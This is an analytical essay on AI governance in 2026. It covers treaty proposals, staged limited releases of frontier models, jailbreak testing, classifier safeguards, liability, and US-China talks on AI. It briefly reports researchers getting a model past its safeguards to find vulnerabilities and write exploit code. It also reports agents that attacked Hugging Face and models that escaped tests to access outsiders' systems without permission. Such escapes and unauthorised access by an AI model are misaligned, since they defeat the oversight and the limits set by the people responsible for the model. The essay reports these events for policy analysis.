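Some people would let AI spread widely and restrain only the most powerful systems. Scher and colleagues would restrain them mainly by limiting training, and Aguirre by keeping AI a tool. Anthropic has supported something similar. It released Fable 5 while calling for a synchronized global slowdown of frontier development, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic has an obvious conflict of interest because it builds the systems whose development it wants slowed, though it may be right that stopping unilaterally would achieve little.

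Senator Bernie Sanders wants to slow both the use and the development of AI. In December 2025 he called for a moratorium on new data centers to give democracy time to catch up and to ensure that ordinary people share the benefits. Job losses and the concentration of wealth may be reason enough to support this, even for someone who doesn't believe in ASI. But a moratorium would also delay safe and useful systems, and a national one might move construction abroad.

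Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, oppose most restraints on the most advanced AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society over decades, much as electricity did, because organizations and laws adapt slowly, especially where mistakes can be fatal. They think confining powerful AI to a few developers would be hard to enforce and would make everyone depend on those few. They would instead build resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, through stronger cyber defenses, incident reports and more technical expertise in government. For example, a marketer and a fraudster might ask a model for the same persuasive email, so an email provider may be better placed to stop the fraud.

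The Trump administration also wants to advance the use and development of AI, but it relies more on competition and companies' own controls. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, promoted AI adoption at a summit in February and again rejected global governance, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

Resilience is a good response to the misuse of models that anyone can download, since nobody can recall them, but a weaker response to loss of control inside a laboratory. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so before any customer had adopted them, so slow adoption did not protect the company. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better ordinary security would have stopped the attack. That is plausible for today's agents, but such security is much less likely to stop an ASI.

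If the gravest danger comes from AI systems nobody has built yet, it makes sense to restrict the development of more advanced systems and let existing AI spread. But this works only if governments can keep customers' money and chips from going into forbidden training.

### China's AI Plus plan

China promotes rapid adoption of AI while calling for control over it. Its cabinet, the State Council, published the AI Plus plan in August 2025 to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. The plan aims for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent "penetration" by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. A phone with an AI assistant might count the same as a factory that agents help run, so meeting these targets wouldn't necessarily mean large economic gains.

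The same plan calls for monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses to AI risks. Since 2023 China has also said internationally that AI should always remain under human control. Its rules require many companies to pass a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public. But none of these documents limits the size of a training run, and the rules on generative AI exempt developers who don't offer their systems to the Chinese public. In September 2026 China joined the rest of the G20 in endorsing the Carolina Principles, a nonbinding framework that discourages countries from creating new AI regulators.

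AI Plus could make a treaty either easier or harder for China to accept. A government that mainly wants factories and hospitals to use AI could get much of what it wants from existing models. But as the economy came to rely more on AI, limits on chips would do it more harm.

### Testing and limited release

Anthropic's release of its Mythos models shows how safeguards work in practice. Before a release, developers and outside experts usually measure what a model can do and then look for techniques that get around its safeguards, called jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is more serious because it unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior, such as many kinds of hacking.

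Anthropic invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak in Fable 5, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. Britain's AI Security Institute, however, made progress toward one in a short test. Finding nothing is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If testers find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is

e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ᵏ, where *k* = *λ*.

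That chance is still 5 percent when *λ* is 0.003, so the result is compatible with equally skilled attackers finding about 30 in 10,000 hours, which is not long for a product with a very large number of users. Anthropic expects someone to find one eventually.

A limited release lets defenders use a model before attackers can. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. Access later widened to several hundred organizations.

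Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, nine weeks after the first partners got access. This head start was useful only if the partners could fix flaws in that time and no competitor released an equally capable model first. Anthropic chose the partners, most of them large American companies, so many smaller organizations and foreign governments had to wait.

Fable 5 has stricter safeguards than Mythos 5, the restricted version of the same model. Smaller AI systems called classifiers look for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also keeps business customers' data for 30 days to detect attacks, which somewhat reduces their privacy.

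The classifiers switched models in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Suppose the figure is 5 percent and one session in 10,000 comes from an attacker. Even if the classifiers catch every attacker, 499 of every 500 flagged sessions come from innocent users. Giving those users a weaker model is much better than banning them, but a biologist with a legitimate question still loses access to the stronger one.

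### Human approval, incident reports and liability

A business that lets an AI agent act on its behalf can require a person to approve actions that would be hard or impossible to undo. Suppose a bank's agent makes 1,000 payments a day, 20 of them above $10,000, and checking a payment takes five minutes. Checking them all would take 83 hours of work a day, but checking only the large ones would take less than two. The bank would also need a limit on the daily total, because an agent could split one large payment into many small ones.

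Human approval of an AI agent's work can become a formality when the agent is usually right. The EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much and stop them. Such oversight is harder when an agent produces thousands of lines of code that its supervisor couldn't have written.

Incident reports let other companies look for the same fault in their own systems. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from tests and accessed outsiders' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. A company that reports a failure risks lawsuits and lost customers, so voluntary reporting will probably miss some of the worst ones. Deadlines and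 protection for whistleblowers would make it harder for companies to leave failures unreported.

Liability gives developers a financial reason to prevent harm. A revised EU directive makes producers liable for injury and property damage from defective software, including AI, without proof of negligence. It covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026.

A company can't pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The average harm is $10 billion a year, but the company's own average loss is at most $2 billion, so it has too little reason to spend money on prevention. Compulsory insurance could help with moderately large accidents, but not with a catastrophe that left no one to make or pay a claim.

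### Taking Fable 5 offline

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government used its export control powers to bar foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The order came after Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

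Anthropic objected that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupted harmless programming more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and the 19-day suspension ended the next day, according to McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026).

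Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had good reason to present the order as a mistake. The episode still shows that a government can get a model off the market within hours if one company runs it. The same order would have done little to stop people from using a model they had already downloaded.

It also shows why officials need a standard for deciding when to act. Anthropic and several other companies have begun drafting one that would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would score low on added ability if Anthropic's tests were sound. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a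 transparent process set out in law. Such a process would be fairer than a sudden order, though it would need an emergency procedure for dangers that can't wait.

### What the rules require and which ones bind

The EU AI Act requires developers of models that pose systemic risk to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents without undue delay. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail, such as a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. The rules on human oversight are in a separate part of the act, which covers high-risk uses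 such as hiring and credit. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing much of that part to as late as December 2027.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, is voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor and report to an independent committee of its board. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have agreed to hire the auditors by December 31, with January dates for control standards and board reviews. Mascellino reported that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord gives no official the power to make a company fix a serious fault that an auditor finds.

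In the Paris declaration of November 9, the signatories commit to common evaluation methods, published findings and faster sharing of information about serious incidents (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Developers promise to be able to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". Governments recognize the need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, but don't agree on a rule.

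Six governments were on the first list of signatories to the Paris Call, and Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone joined soon after. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta had not, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. The declaration sets no shared limit on risk, so two developers could both keep their promises and still disagree about when to shut a model down.

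| | EU AI Act | White House Accord | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Required for systemic-risk models | Promised | Promised, with common methods to follow |
| Outside checks | Commission can evaluate models | Independent auditor | Independent evaluation where appropriate |
| Incidents | Report serious ones to the Commission | Internal reports to a board committee | Faster sharing among companies and governments |
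| Stopping a model | Commission can demand withdrawal | No new government power | Developers promise shutdown mechanisms |
| Legally binding? | Yes | No | No |

### Models that stay inside the laboratory

Rules on release do little about a model that a company has trained but not released. The EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble says that purely internal use generally doesn't count as putting a model on the market, unless that use is essential to a product for others or affects people's rights. A company must notify the European Commission when it knows a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk, which may be before release. But the company could still argue that the Act's main duties don't apply to a model it uses only for its own AI research.

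Some of the worst recent failures happened during testing, and recursive self-improvement could begin with models that no customer has used. Strict release rules might make this problem worse. A company that expected regulators to reject its best model could sell a weaker one and use the better one internally to design a successor. Its customers would be safer, but outsiders would know less about the most capable system.

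Governments can regulate what happens inside AI laboratories. The June export order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to send summaries to the state, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The MIRI draft would go further and let inspectors examine large models during training.

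Amodei's suggested cooling-off period would also apply to models that a company never releases. If it lasted until outside testers had approved each new model, the model might sit idle for weeks. Companies in a race would resist the delay, and inspectors would need access to computer logs to tell whether anyone had used the model early.

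## How a treaty could come about

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty doesn't yet exist. In an appendix to the MIRI draft, they sketch how the United States and China might reach a treaty in six stages. They call this scenario hypothetical and do not recommend it.

In the first stage, the two leaders jointly rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. Both countries start tracking chips and researching verification, while other interested governments begin talks. In the second stage, officials set up secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, and tell each other about large training runs in advance. In the third stage, governments negotiate binding limits and test methods for checking how chips are used. The full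 treaty takes effect in the fourth stage. The last two stages cover research on making ASI safe and, eventually, building it.

Each stage requires more trust than the one before, because governments reveal more by listing every large data center than by reporting an accident, and more still by letting foreign inspectors in. By December 2026, governments had carried out parts of the first two stages.

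### The United Nations in September

World leaders met in New York for the UN General Assembly two months after the attack on Hugging Face. On September 21, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the Assembly had created in 2025 to assess the evidence, warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". The warning appears in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), an account of the week from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

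The same day, a group of governments led by Finland and Norway issued a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

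The 22 original signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The list did not include the United States, China, France, Britain, Japan or India.

The third request comes closest to a treaty, but under it a dangerous advance would lead only to a meeting. That could still be useful, because governments that had already agreed on what counts as dangerous would spend less time arguing about whether to be alarmed. But the Call doesn't define the thresholds, and the companies most likely to cross them are in the two countries that didn't sign. The signatories' strongest leverage may be the Netherlands' control over ASML's chipmaking machines.

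On Tuesday the Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for the "responsible pacing" of AI. Presidents Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls, but President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On Wednesday the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, none of which would limit what a company may build.

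Aguirre welcomed the appeals but thought they didn't go far enough. He wants every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, halt recursive self-improvement, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. The European Union could impose such a ban without agreement from the United States or China, and its market is large enough that the ban would hurt the companies. But the EU's own firms and hospitals would lose access to the products, and a company could keep training a model it wasn't allowed to sell there.

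### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

The United States and China had talked about AI before 2026 without much success. The Americans sent technical experts to a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade (MacCarthy and Schonander, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

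After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, but gave no date. The United States had issued no similar statement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did speak of a "protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from nonstate actors.

Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York on September 20. The talks left out export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", its name for all AI, while the announcement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua,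 *Urgent* (2026), called it artificial intelligence.

The White House fact sheet didn't define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it was unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). As of mid-November, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

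Whether a channel works depends on these details. After Chernobyl in 1986, governments took five months to adopt a convention specifying which nuclear accidents a country must report and what information it must give, including the time, place and likely cause. Swedish monitors had detected the radiation before the Soviet government admitted the accident. AI agents that escape from a test may leave no such trace abroad, so an AI channel depends even more on reports from the country where the accident happens. If agents escaped from an American laboratory and the company contained them within an hour, a vague agreement would let the US government decide it had nothing to report.

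A communication channel also works only if the other side answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The September agreement does include faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 for about an hour. Beforehand, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

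The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes him applying this first to "any military decisions" and then to the much narrower "major military actions". Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). An officer who approves a thousand AI-selected targets with one click would count as involved. The agreement would also let either army build an ASI, provided that a person ordered the attacks.

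China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it doesn't mention a military agreement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders also agreed to establish basic guardrails for AI safety, which China's account doesn't mention either. Neither China's account nor Bessent's interview gives any result from the November dialogue.

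The United States and China kept competing throughout. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

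### Should the two countries negotiate at all?

MacCarthy and Schonander think the dialogue will do more good if nobody tries to turn it into a treaty. They want technical experts to share what they know about a few risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and unreliable software, without either side demanding concessions. Each country would adopt precautions because it wanted them anyway. Their model is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which neither leader's restraint depended on the other's. The two governments might agree on red lines once they had rebuilt some trust.

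Others want more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, thinks the talks should aim for agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. The analyst Paul Triolo suggests a system for managing crises, with red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and the theft of models.

Parallel action is a sensible way to begin, because China is unlikely to discuss its laboratories' weaknesses if it expects demands in return. It also suits precautions that make a country safer whatever its rival does, such as keeping a human in charge of its missiles. But in the game between two states, a government that thinks the risk of catastrophe is low gains by developing ASI alone. To give up ASI, it needs assurance that its rival has stopped too, which information about testing methods can't provide.

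Export controls will be hard to keep separate for the same reason. Governments can discuss laboratory safety without mentioning chips, but a treaty that limits training has to settle who may own chips. China might reasonably object to registering its chips with a country that is trying to stop it from buying more.

### How far along the path governments are

The steps have come in a different order from the one Scher and colleagues imagined. The two governments agreed on an incident channel, part of the second stage, without first issuing the declaration on forbidden uses. Companies and some governments have also made voluntary promises, including the White House Accord and the Paris declaration.

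| Stage | Done by December 2026 | Still missing | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Joint commitments, first tracking of chips | Reported understandings on military decisions and safety guardrails; talks among other governments | Joint declaration on forbidden uses; promise on cyberattacks | Partly |
| 2. Channels, disclosures and notice of training runs | Agreement to set up a dialogue and an incident channel; voluntary promises | Definition of an incident; yearly disclosures; notice of large runs | Begun |
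| 3. Negotiated limits and tested verification | Researchers' experiments with sensors on single chips | Talks on limits; joint trials in real data centers | No |
| 4. Binding limits and wide membership | Draft treaties by private groups | Governments willing to sign one | No |
| 5. Safety research under a treaty | Research without a treaty | The time a halt would provide | No |
| 6. Building ASI safely | Nothing | A proven method | No |

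The promise on cyberattacks looks especially distant. After the Beijing meeting, Trump told reporters that Xi had brought up American cyberattacks on China. Trump added, "what they do, we do too."

Advance notice of training runs might be the easiest measure to add. Each government would only have to tell the other when a run above an agreed size was about to start, much as the United States and Russia have notified each other of missile launches. This would require no inspectors and no limits on what companies train. It would also give both sides practice in defining a training run before anything important depended on the definition. Companies would object that the notices revealed their plans, and nobody could check that a government had reported every run.

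### What China has proposed

In its official texts, China supports an international institution more openly than the United States does. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports discussions within the UN on creating a body to govern AI, which is close to the third request in the Call for Control. In July 2025 China published an action plan that calls for risk testing and for sharing information about threats. China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters.

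None of these texts proposes a ban on ASI or a limit on training. They emphasize access for developing countries, and the 2023 initiative opposes exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures", which in practice means American export controls. China might therefore welcome the seat and veto that the MIRI draft gives it but still object to withholding chips from countries outside the treaty.

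*‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi told Trump in Washington in September that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Xi has repeated the phrase about human control at each recent meeting, and the Call for Control uses almost the same words. Almost any government can accept the phrase because it leaves open who must be able to stop what. A laboratory might claim to have met the standard because it could switch off its newest model, even while it trained something it couldn't switch off. American negotiators could easily test China's position by asking which training runs it would stop.

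The two governments also disagree about where rules should come from. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That rules out the institution China has in mind, at least under this administration. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

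### Pressure from legislators and voters

A government can change its position because its own legislators or voters demand it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would put a ban into American law. It had not passed by December and will lapse if it is still unfinished when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, though sponsors can reintroduce it. Republicans lost ground in November's elections (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump could still veto a ban, and overriding him would take two thirds of both houses.

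An American ban alone would delay superintelligence by only the few months that separate American developers from Chinese ones. It could still help bring about a treaty, because a president can more credibly ask China to accept a limit that American law already imposes. Congress could also pass a ban that takes effect once China adopts a matching one. That would answer the objection that a ban gives up the American lead, though it would let Beijing decide when the ban begins.

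ControlAI lobbies legislators directly. By December 2025, more than 100 members of the British Parliament had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. That is about 7 percent of the two houses combined, and many were members of the House of Lords, who don't have to win elections. Signing a statement is also much less politically risky than voting for a law that a large industry opposes.

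Polls show broad support for caution, but the wording matters.

| Poll | Sample | What respondents supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---:|
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans | 60% |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | About 3,100 US adults | Rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | No superhuman AI until proven safe and controllable, or never | 64% |

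With samples of this size, chance alone would usually move a result by only about two percentage points. The questions are a bigger problem. Gallup's question mentions slower progress, but it combines safety with data security, which people may want for reasons unrelated to ASI. The institute's 64 percent includes both people who want a delay and people who want a permanent ban. Groups that campaign for restrictions paid for two of the three polls, and all three were taken before the attack on Hugging Face.

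Support might well fall if a poll question mentioned Chinese inspectors in American data centers or going without a better AI medical assistant. Many people also have an opinion on AI but don't vote based on it. The polls are good evidence that a politician could back limits without offending most voters, but weaker evidence that voters would punish a politician who didn't.

### Whether a crisis would change minds

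Supporters of a treaty often reply that political will can appear quickly after a disaster. Within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a hotline between their capitals and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Scher and colleagues want leaders to have measures ready for when political will appears.

The Cuban missile crisis sped up the 1963 test ban treaty, but the treaty was nearly ready by then. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958, and the treaty covered only the kinds that each side could detect without inspectors. It left out underground tests, which were the hardest part to agree on. Similarly, after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments adopted a convention on reporting nuclear accidents within five months but took eight years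 to adopt one on the safety of nuclear plants.

The attack on Hugging Face was a small test of how governments and companies respond to an AI incident. Over about the next ten weeks, they produced the Call for Control, the agreement on an incident channel and the White House Accord, but no binding limits. These steps mostly demanded little of the participants. A worse incident might achieve more.

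A crisis could also make a treaty less likely. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, the United States responded by spending much more on its own space and weapons programs. If a Chinese model shut down an American power grid, Congress might be more likely to fund a crash program than to invite Chinese inspectors. An accident that harmed both countries and was only a company's fault would be a better basis for an agreement. The worst possibility, for people who fear ASI most, is that the first disaster to change minds is one the world can't recover from.

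Preparation would improve the odds in any of these cases. Scher and colleagues list work that governments could start now, without a treaty, such as locating AI chips, funding trials of verification methods, and training potential inspectors. They also ask governments not to build secret data centers. A chip register takes less than a year to set up, but secure monitoring hardware may take up to five years. If public alarm lasted six months, leaders could use only what already existed. This preparation is worthwhile even to someone who doubts that ASI is near, because the register would also help catch chip smugglers.

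### When a weak agreement gets in the way

Some campaigners worry that a declaration lets leaders claim success and go home. Whether that makes it worse than nothing depends on how much good it does and how far it lowers the chance of something stronger. Suppose a binding treaty would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points and has a 20 percent chance of coming about, so that it's worth 2 points on average. A declaration cuts the risk by 1 point if no treaty follows. With the declaration in place, let *q* be the remaining chance of a treaty. The declaration is then worthwhile if

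10*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*) > 2,

which is true when *q* is above about 11 percent. It could nearly halve the chance of a treaty and still be worth having. But if the declaration cuts the risk by only a tenth of a point, *q* must stay above 19 percent, and even a slight distraction would do more harm than good.

Past treaties support both sides of the argument. In 1985 governments signed a convention on the ozone layer that contained no limits on CFCs, and two and a half years later they used it as the basis for the Montreal Protocol. In 1992 they signed a framework convention on climate change, and the world's carbon dioxide emissions have since risen by more than half. The ozone negotiators had clearer evidence of harm and an industry with substitutes to sell. AI looks more like climate change in both respects, so the campaigners' worry is reasonable.

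A weak agreement is more likely to lead to a stronger one if it gives negotiators things they can reuse, such as a definition, a date for the next meeting, or a duty to report. The US-China channel has little of this so far, but the two governments could add it without restricting any company. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. They could publish a definition of an incident, name the officials who will respond, and schedule a drill based on a fictional accident.
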